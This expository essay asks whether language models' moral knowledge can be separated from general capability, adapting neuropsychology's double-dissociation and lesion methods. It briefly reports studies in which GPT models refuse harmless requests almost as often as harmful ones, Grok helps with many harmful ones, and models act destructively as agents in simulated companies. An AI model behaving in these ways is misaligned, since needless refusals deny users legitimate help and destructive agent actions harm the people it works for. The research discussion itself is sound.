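# Can knowledge of values and general capability come apart inside language models?

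## The question and the terms it needs

Neuropsychology is the study of how brain damage changes what people can do. If a stroke takes away one ability and leaves another intact, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation, and the two abilities probably do not depend on exactly the same tissue. Researchers can study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way. They can disable or disrupt part of a model, which counts as a lesion, and then test what the model can still do.

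The question is whether a language model's knowledge of right and wrong is separable from its general ability. Two patterns of damage would be evidence that it is. A damaged model might fail to tell a cruel act from a kind one but still solve equations and write working code. Or a damaged model might lose its mathematics but still judge moral cases as well as before. Either pattern alone would be weak evidence, but the two together would be much stronger, for reasons illustrated by two patients with reading disorders.

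### Two readers

In a single dissociation, one kind of damage impairs task A and spares task B. In a double dissociation, another kind of damage also impairs B and spares A. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), illustrates the idea with two people who lost part of their ability to read. English has regular words such as "tint", which follow the usual spelling rules, and irregular ones such as "pint", which break them. Readers can also pronounce unfamiliar, made-up strings such as "wint", but only by applying the rules.

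Patient KT read all regular words and non-words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

KT's scores alone could mean only that irregular words are harder, so any damage to reading affects them first. WB rules out the simplest version of this explanation, because WB failed on the items KT found easy. The traditional explanation for both patients is that skilled readers have two routes from print to sound. *Testing for the Dual-Route Cascade Reading Model in the Brain* describes a lexical route, which handles familiar words, including irregular ones, and a second route, which converts letters to sounds by rule. On this account, KT had lost much of the first route and WB the second. Inferring two separate mechanisms from two such patients has failed in known cases, but it is easy to see why the inference is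 appealing.

To apply the same method to language models, researchers can use moral judgment as one task and, say, arithmetic as the other. The "patients" are then copies of one model, each with different damage. Models have an advantage over human patients because the copies start out identical and researchers can test them before and after the damage. Neurologists seldom have scores from before a patient's stroke.

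### Knowing, being able, and acting

Values knowledge, general capability and conduct are easy to confuse. Values knowledge is a model's ability to recognise moral and social norms and judge cases by them, whether or not it acts on them. General capability is competence at tasks that do not depend on values, such as language, mathematics, coding and factual questions. Conduct is what a model does or says, including whether it refuses a request.

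The distinction between the first and the last follows one that the philosopher Seth Lazar draws within what he calls normative competence in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical competence is the disposition to take those actions. Lazar notes that a person can be strong in either one and weak in the other. They may know what is right but be disinclined to do it, or reason badly about ethics but have decent instincts. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar hold that a language model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them, and that models currently understand those concepts much better than they act on them.

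"Competence" has a second sense in this literature, which draws a different distinction from the first. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's underlying knowledge (competence) and the use of it (performance), as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), performance in ethics means producing morally acceptable outputs, and competence means being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A correct verdict on a written dilemma is then only performance, since a model might reach it by imitating the surface of moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Values knowledge, as defined above, is less demanding than competence in this sense, because it requires a model to recognize and judge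 cases soundly, however it arrives at those judgments.

Researchers mostly measure a language model's moral competence by asking it to judge cases. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate this competence, and all but one used this method. The cases come from psychological questionnaires, trolley problems (in which one must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several), or a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In 52 of the papers, researchers scored the model by its agreement with a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many such cases, so a mismatch need not be a mistake.

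The objection is weaker against a lesion study, which compares the same model before and after damage, but it still constrains the choice of test. If the test uses contested dilemmas, a model that changes its answers after damage may have moved from one reasonable view to another, so the change wouldn't show that it had lost anything. Clear cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, are better test items.

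Moral scores also depend on the form of the test. Lazar discusses a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. When models analysed the cases, the best of them met roughly 60 to 70% of the criteria by weight. Lazar and a colleague then had models write the criteria themselves, and scores on the same scheme went as high as 89%. Because scores can differ this much without any lesion, a drop in one moral score is not enough to show a loss of moral knowledge.

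Tests of general capability are more familiar. Humanity's Last Exam sets expert-level questions, and LiveCodeBench sets programming problems.

Tests of conduct give the model a chance to act, and the simplest record whether it refuses. Lazar ran one such test with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in which users asked for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm no one. The test also included control requests that deserved a refusal. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests and many of the harmful ones. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar blames the failures on how companies train their models to behave, and thinks the models are capable of doing better. If that is right, a refusal alone is weak evidence of whether a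 model has judged the request to be wrong.

Other tests of conduct have the model work as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that models with good scores on moral judgment can act destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflict or when they are under social pressure, which it calls a "knowing-doing gap". Bad behaviour after damage in a lesion study therefore does not show a loss of values knowledge, and researchers also have to ask the damaged model to judge the act.

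### Why the two patterns are not equally easy to look for

"General capability" covers many tasks that can fail separately. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) divide the abilities that researchers test in language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. They point out that a model which fails a reasoning problem may have reasoned badly, lost track of the information, or attended to the wrong part of it, and that models can do well on difficult expert questions but remain unreliable at counting. Tests therefore support a claim that damage to a model "spared capability" only for the range of abilities they cover, and researchers who report that damage "destroyed capability" need to specify which one.

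Moral reasoning sits in the top layer of this scheme, among the abilities that coordinate simpler ones. For example, a nurse might inject a patient with the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the vial. To judge the nurse, a reader has to understand the sentences, keep the facts in mind, and see that the nurse believed the drug was the right one. That last step requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Fang and colleagues took their layers from research on human development and do not claim that language models have the same internal structure. But any system, including a language model, has to understand the story to judge the nurse.

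Researchers can therefore look for the second pattern only among abilities that judging a moral case does not require. Nearly all moral tests for language models are in writing (only five of the 69 surveyed papers used anything except text), so a model that lost language comprehension would fail them too, and no one could observe whether some of its moral judgment survived. Arithmetic and coding are better candidates. Arithmetic is the more obvious one, since nobody needs to add two-digit numbers to see that the nurse made an honest mistake.

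The same difficulty affects the first pattern, but less severely. After damage, a model may fail moral cases because it can no longer track who believed what. A researcher whose only tests of general capability were mathematics and coding would miss this and wrongly report a loss of values knowledge.

Language ability may also be separate from other abilities. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that the human brain areas that process language are distinct from the systems for knowledge and reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar separation in six language models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a study Fedorenko also worked on. They gave the models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (which includes arithmetic), social reasoning and physical reasoning. When they disrupted the small set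 of neurons most important for one language task, the models made grammatical errors and their accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4% on average, but accuracy on tasks in the other three areas fell by less than 0.5%.

This is consistent with the point about comprehension, because these models could evidently still understand the questions. They had lost something closer to grammatical accuracy, and a model could perhaps judge a case without that. The term "language" is therefore too broad for what a model must keep in order to judge a case.

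### What is inside a language model

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a typical layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, so that "it" can pick up information from the noun it stands for. A feed-forward block then processes the numbers at each token separately. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token.

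A neuron, in a language model, is one hidden unit in a layer's feed-forward block. It is a small sum, and the resemblance to a brain cell is loose. In the simple networks that Bullinaria describes, unit *i* takes the outputs of the units *j* before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve σ:

$$\text{out}_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{prev}_j\Big)$$

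Language models use different curves and far more units, but they work on the same principle. The weights *w* stay fixed after training. The units' outputs, called activations, change with every text and together make up the model's internal activity. A researcher can therefore damage a model by changing its weights or by overriding its activations as it runs. A property such as harmfulness may appear as a pattern across many units rather than in a single neuron, so researchers often work with these patterns, which they call directions.

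Han and colleagues found that the most important neurons for each of the four kinds of task were mainly in the middle and later layers. Only the language tasks also had a substantial number in the early layers, which fits the idea that a model parses a text first and reasons about it afterwards.

Training sets the weights. The network produces an output, a program measures the error *E* against the right answer, and every weight shifts a little in the direction that reduces the error:

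$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the right answer is the next token in a real text, and the process repeats over a very large body of writing.

Training examples all adjust the same weights, so learning one thing can alter another. Bullinaria shows this in a small network that learns to read aloud. Extra training on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", while extra training on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse and extra training on "comb" made little difference. Similarly, nothing guarantees that training a language model on arithmetic will leave its ethics unchanged, or vice versa.

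Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue a text in almost any voice, virtuous or dishonest. Companies then post-train it to behave like a helpful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the responses they prefer. Lazar describes the base model as a superposition of billions of possible characters, one of which post-training makes dominant. He and two colleagues found some support for this when they asked models to choose repeatedly between pairs of statements and checked whether the choices were consistent. The one base model he mentions, GLM 4.5 Base, scored 10% for coherence, while the best models scored between 70 and 80%.

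Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from predicting the next token, much as they pick up other knowledge, but leaves open how far post-training adds to that understanding or only draws it out. Assistant-style refusals, by contrast, come largely from post-training. If that division is roughly right, further training could undo a model's refusals while leaving most of its knowledge of values in place.

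## What a double dissociation can show

The argument that two opposite patterns of damage are evidence of two separate functions goes back to a 1955 review by the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. The philosopher Martin Davies reconstructs the argument in *Double Dissociation* (2010) and asks how much it can establish.

Damage to both temporal lobes, which lie at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber wanted to know whether this tissue served vision in particular or did something more general. Showing that people with the same damage could still tell things apart by touch would not be enough, because both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight being more easily impaired. Teuber called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

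Karl Lashley's experiments on rats gave Teuber a reason to worry about single dissociations. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once they had lost more than 15% of their cortex, whichever part it was, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore show a single dissociation between the two mazes, although no part of its cortex was reserved for either.

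Teuber therefore wanted a patient with damage elsewhere and the reverse problem. Suppose patient A, with temporal damage, fails a visual task but passes a touch task, while patient B, with damage elsewhere, fails the touch task but passes the visual one. A's failure is evidence that the visual task depends on the tissue A lost, and B's success is evidence that it does not depend on the tissue B lost. B also lost touch while keeping sight, which counts against the idea that touch is simply harder to damage. The same reasoning with the tasks swapped suggests that touch has its own site.

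Teuber said that "conclusive proof" requires this pattern. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later called the argument pragmatic but "no less valuable for that".

Two patients with memory problems show the value of a double dissociation. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, fitted this model. HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory, so he seemed to have lost only the later stage. Patient KF contradicted the model because, after a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a case was theoretically impossible.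 Psychologists then moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by a route other than short-term memory.

The same reasoning applies to language models. If judging moral cases required everything arithmetic requires and something more, damage could remove a model's moral judgment and spare its arithmetic, but not the reverse. A damaged copy that lost its arithmetic but still judged cases well would be the counterpart of KF.

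### What the inference assumes

Later neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's condition that the two patients have damage in different places. They infer separate modules, meaning parts of the mental system that work somewhat independently, wherever those parts lie in the brain. Davies sets out three assumptions behind this inference.

One assumption is modularity, the idea that the normal mind consists of separate parts. For language models, this is closer to what we are trying to find out than to something we can assume. Nobody designs a model with a component for ethics, so if there is one, it arose in training.

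Another assumption is subtractivity, which means that damage can remove or weaken parts of the system but cannot add new ones or reorganise the rest. A patient may still work around the damage using the remaining parts, so a normal score does not show that the patient does the task in the normal way. Language models can also partly compensate for damage.

The last assumption, universality, is that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. Without it, nobody could combine HM and KF into one argument, since their memories might have worked differently from the start. Identical copies of one language model satisfy this assumption exactly. Models from different companies may not, so a study that damages moral judgment in one model and arithmetic in another provides weaker evidence than a study that damages each in a separate copy of the same model.

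Even where all three hold, a double dissociation may never appear. Two modules can be spread through the same tissue, so that any injury hits both. Bullinaria and Chater make a similar point about large networks in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993). Suppose a network has 100 units for long multiplication, another 100 for long division, and 200 other units. A very small random lesion might hit only one module, but a large one would almost certainly hit both. Failing to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence that two abilities share machinery.

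### One resource, two opposite profiles

A resource artefact is a dissociation that arises because two tasks make different demands on one shared resource. A single dissociation can arise in this way if one task is simply harder. Shallice showed in 1988 that different amounts of damage to the resource can also produce an apparent double dissociation. Suppose that two tasks draw on a single resource and that a share *r* of it survives an injury. Accuracy on task 1 falls in a straight line as the resource shrinks. Task 2 withstands mild damage and then fails quickly:

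$$\text{task 1} = 100r \qquad\qquad \text{task 2} = 100\,(3r^2 - 2r^3)$$

With three quarters of the resource left, performance on task 2 is 100 × (1.6875 − 0.84375), or about 84%. With one quarter left, it is 100 × (0.1875 − 0.03125), or about 16%.

| Patient | Share of the resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 0.75 | 75% | 84% |
| Severe damage | 0.25 | 25% | 16% |

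The patient with mild damage does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the patient with severe damage does the reverse. Their profiles are opposite, even though both tasks depend on a single resource and performance on each rises steadily with it. The patient with mild damage scores higher on both tasks, which is a sign that the opposite profiles are not evidence of separate resources.

If more of a resource never makes a task harder, a patient who beats another on task 1 must have more of the resource left, and so cannot do worse on task 2. One resource of this kind therefore cannot explain a crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task. To find a crossover, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task, as well as comparing the two tasks within each patient. The readers KT and WB show a crossover, since KT read made-up words much better than WB did,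 and WB read irregular words much better than KT did.

A double dissociation between two damaged copies of a language model requires each copy to outperform the other on one task. Suppose one copy is better at judging moral cases than at arithmetic, and the other is better at arithmetic than at judging moral cases. If the same copy scores higher on both tasks, the two may differ only in how damaged they are.

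### Reversed association

A crossover rules out a single resource that helps both tasks, but not a single variable that helps one task and harms the other. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner therefore proposed a stricter pattern in 1988, which they called reversed association. It requires at least three conditions, with the two task scores changing in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

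In a hypothetical test, a model labels acts as wrong or harmless, and researchers score its answers on the two kinds of act separately. The figures below are invented.

| Copy of the model | Wrong acts labelled correctly | Harmless acts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 99% |
| Confused | 60% | 60% |
| Undamaged | 90% | 90% |
| Strict | 99% | 40% |

The lenient and strict copies make a perfect crossover, but a single difference explains it: how readily each copy calls an act wrong. Greater readiness raises the score on wrong acts and lowers the score on harmless ones, and the undamaged copy falls between the other two. The crossover is therefore not evidence of separate modules for recognising wrong acts and harmless acts.

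The confused copy's scores are inconsistent with this explanation. Going down the table, scores on wrong acts rise at every step. If the copies differed only in readiness to condemn, scores on harmless acts would have to fall at every step, but they fall, rise and fall again. Something else must vary too, perhaps how well the copies understand the stories. In general, if two scores depend on a single variable, and each only rises or only falls as that variable increases, then a plot of one score against the other can never change direction, as it does in a reversed association.

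The undamaged model can serve as one of the conditions. Suppose it scores 90% on both moral cases and arithmetic, one lesion lowers these scores to 40% and 80%, and another lowers them to 80% and 40%. Each lesion lowers both scores, but the two scores change in opposite directions from one lesion to the other, so this is a reversed association. A cleaner result, in which the spared score stayed at exactly 90% each time, would be harder to interpret, because the undamaged model could lie in the middle of a single scale, with the two lesions pushing it towards opposite ends. Researchers can look for this by varying the amount of damage.

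The rule also assumes that each score only rises or only falls as the variable increases. Christopher Kello and colleagues, whose work Davies describes, trained a network and then changed a single setting, the strength of the signals into its hidden units. Low values favoured unfamiliar items and high values favoured exceptions to the rules. If some middle value of such a setting is best for both kinds of item, changing that one variable could even produce a reversed association.

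### What happens in damaged networks

Simulations let researchers test the inference on systems whose structure they know. David Plaut ran the best-known one in 1995, using the kind of network that Plaut and Shallice had described in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as saying "ocean" for "river". Most also find concrete words easier than abstract ones. Patient PW, for example, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Patient CAV showed the reverse, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. This crossover seems to require separate modules for the two kinds of word.

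Plaut's network had no such modules. According to Bullinaria, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with small hidden layers between them. It learned 40 words. A feed-forward pathway ran from the letters to a rough version of a word's meaning. Ten "clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the units for meaning, then pulled this rough version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Every word used both the pathway and the loop. Concrete words differed from abstract words only in having more features of meaning, which were more strongly correlated.

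When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units, the network lost many of its abstract words but fewer of its concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it lost more of the concrete words. Davies explains this as two complementary resource artefacts. The clean-up loop works better for concrete words because their meanings are richer, so it can correct a poor first guess. Concrete words therefore depend more on the loop, and losing it affects them more than abstract words.

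Defenders of the traditional inference can answer Plaut's result by pointing out that the pathway and the loop are distinct parts that do somewhat different jobs. This reply is harder to make about the simpler network in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, where Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) connected 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. The network had no hidden layer and no separate clean-up units. The researchers trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients, and then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

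Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete ones. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage at a single site. Their criterion is lenient, because it required only that a copy's errors be larger for one kind of word, even if both kinds had suffered. Some of the copies that did worse on concrete words may therefore reflect only chance differences between lesions. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only the deficit for concrete words.

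Chance matters most in small networks. In 1993, Bullinaria and Chater trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy eight-digit binary strings, except that it had to flip the last three digits of any string beginning 1111 or 0000. This gave 224 strings that followed the copying rule and 32 exceptions. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 50% of the exceptions and only 0.9% of the rule-following strings. Removing a different unit caused errors on 50% of the rule-following strings and 25% of the exceptions. Together, the two lesions produce a crossover, but neither unit had an identifiable function. The crossover arose because a few units had a very large influence on the output.

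When Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks in 1995, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only a single dissociation in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria later examined why size matters. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single connections carried a signal larger than the total reaching the output unit, because other connections cancelled most of it out. Cutting one of them could change performance drastically. With 100 hidden units, there were very few such connections. He found that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid these effects.

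Regular items have an advantage because they reinforce one another in training, as "dint" helped "tint". The network therefore learns them early, and its output for them ends up far from the threshold between right and wrong. Removing connections shrinks the total signal towards zero, so the items nearest the threshold go wrong first. Items the network learned earlier usually withstand more damage as a result.

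Plaut's simulation seemed to contradict this, as did Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of English past tenses, in which irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. Bullinaria thinks the conflict is largely about terminology. Plaut damaged two sites that contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and whether to call those sites modules is a matter of definition. Marchman had trained her network on some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as on regular ones. Frequent training makes an item robust in much the same way as regularity does, so Bullinaria thinks the effect she attributed to regularity was due to frequency.

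He then tested frequency against regularity by training networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varying how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When the ratio was around 30, the networks lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavier damage. He obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network by choosing the amounts of damage carefully and comparing the removal of hidden units with the removal of connections. His earlier conclusion with Chater therefore holds only when frequency does not vary along with regularity.

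A similar balance exists in English, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Moral cases and arithmetic problems probably also differ in how often similar material appears in a language model's training data, and in how far a few general rules cover them. If so, opposite losses after two lesions could reflect these differences, so researchers need to test each ability with several kinds of item.

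Damage before or during learning can produce even more misleading dissociations. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained three copies of one network on past tenses. The intact copy learned them perfectly. The second copy, which lost 80% of its connections before training, reached 75% on regular verbs but only 22% on exceptions. The third kept its connections but often missed the regular ending during training, as a child with a hearing problem might. It reached 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions.

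Together with the intact network's perfect scores, these results form a reversed association. One variable could not easily explain them, and the two damaged copies did have different problems. But the same network handled both kinds of verb, so even this strict pattern does not prove that there are separate modules.

### Telling a difference from chance

If researchers damage a network often enough, some lesions will have unusual effects. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, made 1,065 lesions to a network that formed plurals and past tenses, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Most lesions moderately impaired performance on every kind of word. At the extremes, some impaired irregular nouns but spared regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compare singling out these extremes to the way a neurologist in an emergency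 ward sees many patients with unremarkable mixtures of symptoms and writes up the rare one with a striking pattern.

The size of the categories probably added to the spread. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so each mistake lowered its score by 5% of the starting level. It got more than 2,000 regular nouns right, so one mistake there made almost no difference.

Davies describes a later version by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, with 13,720 random lesions and stricter rules. An ability counted as spared if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level, and as impaired if it fell to 50% or less. In 126 networks, regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs were impaired. One network showed the reverse. Two lesioned networks picked at random would form a double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million, but someone who searched all 13,720 would find one. The uneven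 counts are also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow argue that two separate routes should produce more even numbers.

Researchers can also create a false dissociation in a single patient by misusing a cut-off. Suppose a score counts as impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people. A patient who scores 2.1 below on one task and 1.9 below on another then counts as impaired on the first and normal on the second, although the scores are nearly the same. The difference between two deficits may not be significant even when one deficit is significant and the other is not.

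John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues therefore require a test of the difference itself. On their criteria for a classical dissociation, a patient must score significantly below healthy people on one task but not on the other, and the gap between the two scores must be significantly larger than the gaps found among healthy people. If the patient is impaired on both tasks, a significant gap can still count as a strong dissociation. An early version of their test for the gap is

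$$t = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{(2-2\rho)\,\frac{n+1}{n}}}$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the healthy average, ρ is the correlation between the tasks among healthy people, and *n* is the number of healthy people tested. With 20 of them, *t* has to exceed about 2.09 in either direction. If ρ is 0.5, the patient at −2.1 and −1.9 gets a *t* of only about −0.2. A patient at −2.1 and −0.1 gets about −1.95, which still falls short. With a correlation of 0.8, the same two scores give about −3.1, because healthy people then rarely have such uneven abilities. Crawford and Garthwaite revised the test in 2005, partly because this formula is only approximate when the healthy sample is small.

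Two classical dissociations may not make a crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 70% on both tasks. One patient scores 95% on task 1 and 69% on task 2, while another scores 40% on task 1 and 71% on task 2. Each may meet the criteria for a classical dissociation, but the patients differ by only two points on task 2. A single resource could explain both patterns if task 2 scores stayed near 70% over a wide range of damage. Davies points out that the differences between the patients need their own tests.

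The number of test questions limits what a lesion can show about a language model. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 moral questions and 80% on 200 arithmetic problems, then 71% and 73% after a lesion. If researchers treat the scores before and after as independent samples, the nine-point fall is just significant and the seven-point fall is not. But the two-point difference between the falls has a standard error of about six points, so it is no evidence of a dissociation. Using the same questions before and after allows a more sensitive statistical test, but researchers would still have to test the difference between the falls.

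They also lack a group of healthy people to show how large a gap between scores to expect. Random lesions of the same size can provide a similar baseline. If removing chosen neurons lowers moral scores 20 points more than arithmetic scores, researchers can check how often random removals produce a gap that large.

### Chater's objection and Davies's answer

Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) that even a double dissociation that is large, crosses over, and is too reliable to be chance may reveal very little about the structure of the system. Two tasks might share almost all of their machinery, except for one tiny part that only the first needs and another that only the second needs. Damage to either part would produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation.

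Food allergies can show a double dissociation. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. An investigator who knew nothing of anatomy might wrongly conclude that the body has separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts.

A double dissociation does not require parts that are exclusive to one task. Throwing a javelin and putting a shot use the same hand but press on different areas of skin, so a blister in one place can ruin the javelin throw and spare the shot put, and a blister elsewhere can do the reverse. The tasks can also use their common parts to the same degree, if one task has a back-up that the other lacks. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard with it. If the person's legs are injured instead, they can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. Chater concludes that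 double dissociation cannot be a general principle for discovering the parts of the mind, although a particular one may be good evidence against a particular theory.

Davies accepts that overlapping systems, and even a single system whose parts matter unequally to the two tasks, can produce double dissociations. He does not think this undermines the method, because in his view neuropsychologists never treated a double dissociation as logical proof of separate modules. They use inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the available explanations and favouring the one that best accounts for all the evidence. Network simulations added explanations worth considering, so the comparison is harder than it was when separate modules had no serious rival.

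He expresses the effect on the odds with Bayes' theorem. Let *T*₁ be the theory that one system does both tasks, *T*₂ the theory that there are two systems, and *D* the double dissociation:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

A double dissociation supports two systems (*T*₂) over one (*T*₁) if it is more probable under *T*₂. Davies illustrates this with a simplified brain with only two locations. He supposes that if one system fills the whole brain, the probability that two patients form a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to be spread through the same tissue or to have separate locations. If they share tissue, the probability is again 0.001. If they have separate locations, it is 0.1 for patients with damage in different places and zero for patients with damage in the same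 place. The average over these possibilities is 0.0255, so the finding multiplies the odds on two systems by 25.5. If doctors also know that the two patients' damage is in different places, as Teuber had required, the factor rises to 50.5.

A factor of 25.5 may not be enough, since someone who began at 100 to 1 against two systems would still be at about 4 to 1 against. The probabilities are also invented, and they apply to two patients who weren't chosen for their scores. A researcher who tries thousands of lesions and reports the most striking pair is much more likely to find a double dissociation in a single system, so the finding is much weaker evidence for two systems.

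This answer only partly meets Chater's objection. The allergy case does involve two separate things that can be damaged, but the investigator mistakes them for whole digestive systems. Similarly, a double dissociation between moral judgment and arithmetic could be good evidence that some part of a model matters more to one than to the other, but it would not show whether that part holds most of the model's values knowledge or makes one small contribution to it. Comparing more tasks would help. If the same lesion impaired judgments of cruelty, fairness and honesty in several formats, but spared equally difficult questions about physical events, it would be less likely that the lesion had only damaged a small part specific to one test.

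Language models have two advantages in Davies's calculation. Researchers know exactly where they made each lesion, and each function is in the same place in every copy of a model. They can also replace his invented probabilities with measured ones. Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions already give an estimate for a single-route network. For comparison, Davies suggests building a network with one route trained only on regular verbs and another only on irregular ones, damaging it at random in the same way, and counting how often a double dissociation appears.

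## Moral knowledge after brain damage

Most of the human evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. People who suffer this damage as adults often keep their intelligence and can still explain what a person ought to do, but they run their own lives badly. A few people who suffered similar damage as infants seem never to have learned some of what the first group can still explain.

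### Patient EVR

The best-known adult patient is EVR, who appears as "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994), by the neurologist Antonio Damasio. EVR had a family and a good job with a business firm until a tumour began to press on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Scans showed damage only in the prefrontal cortex, mainly in the ventromedial part.

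After the operation EVR could still understand and sort a client's documents, but he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost his job and then several others, and he divorced twice. He also ignored warnings about a disreputable business partner and lost all his savings. Damasio introduced the term "acquired sociopathy" for this condition, although it suggests more malice than EVR showed. Adults with this kind of damage seldom steal or attack anyone, and the harm they do is usually to themselves.

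EVR's general capability seemed intact. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and arithmetic were normal. He even did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Patients with frontal damage often keep following the old rule.

Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, used five tasks to test whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how people should behave.

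| Task | Example | EVR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | What could someone who broke a spouse's flower pot do to keep the spouse from getting angry? | Normal |
| Considering consequences | A bank teller hands over too much money. What happens next? | Better than the comparison group |
| Finding ways to reach a social goal | Someone moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with good friends. How did that happen? | No impairment |
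| Predicting events | Which of three cartoon panels shows what happens next? | Normal |
| Moral reasoning | Should a man steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why? | Between stages 4 and 5 |

The last task is an interview based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. At stage 1 people reason about obedience and punishment, at stage 4 about maintaining the social order, and at stage 5 about rights and the social contract. Only about 11% of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by age 36, so EVR's score was very good.

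EVR therefore kept both his knowledge of values and his general capability, but his conduct deteriorated. His case is evidence that knowing what is right is not enough to make someone act well. It can't show whether knowledge of values can be separated from general capability, because he lost neither.

### What the tests left out

Damasio noted limits to what these results show. Only the moral interview required EVR to choose a course of action. In the other tasks he just had to think through the possibilities, and after listing many good options in one session he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" The people in the test stories also didn't react to his suggestions, so he never had to rethink them as he would in real life. The tests were almost entirely verbal as well.

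Damasio came to suspect that the problem was emotional. EVR described the ruin of his life calmly and said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. Damasio thought that without such feelings, EVR might be unable to give different options different values. Damasio's team then studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

A later study, *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), casts some doubt on how much social knowledge these patients keep. Researchers gave 37 questions about social situations, mostly using drawings and cartoons, to 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine patients with other prefrontal damage and 23 healthy people. Healthy people got 24.6 right on average. Patients with ventromedial damage on one side of the brain got 20.6, and those with damage on both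 sides got 17.8. Patients with other prefrontal damage did not score significantly below healthy people.

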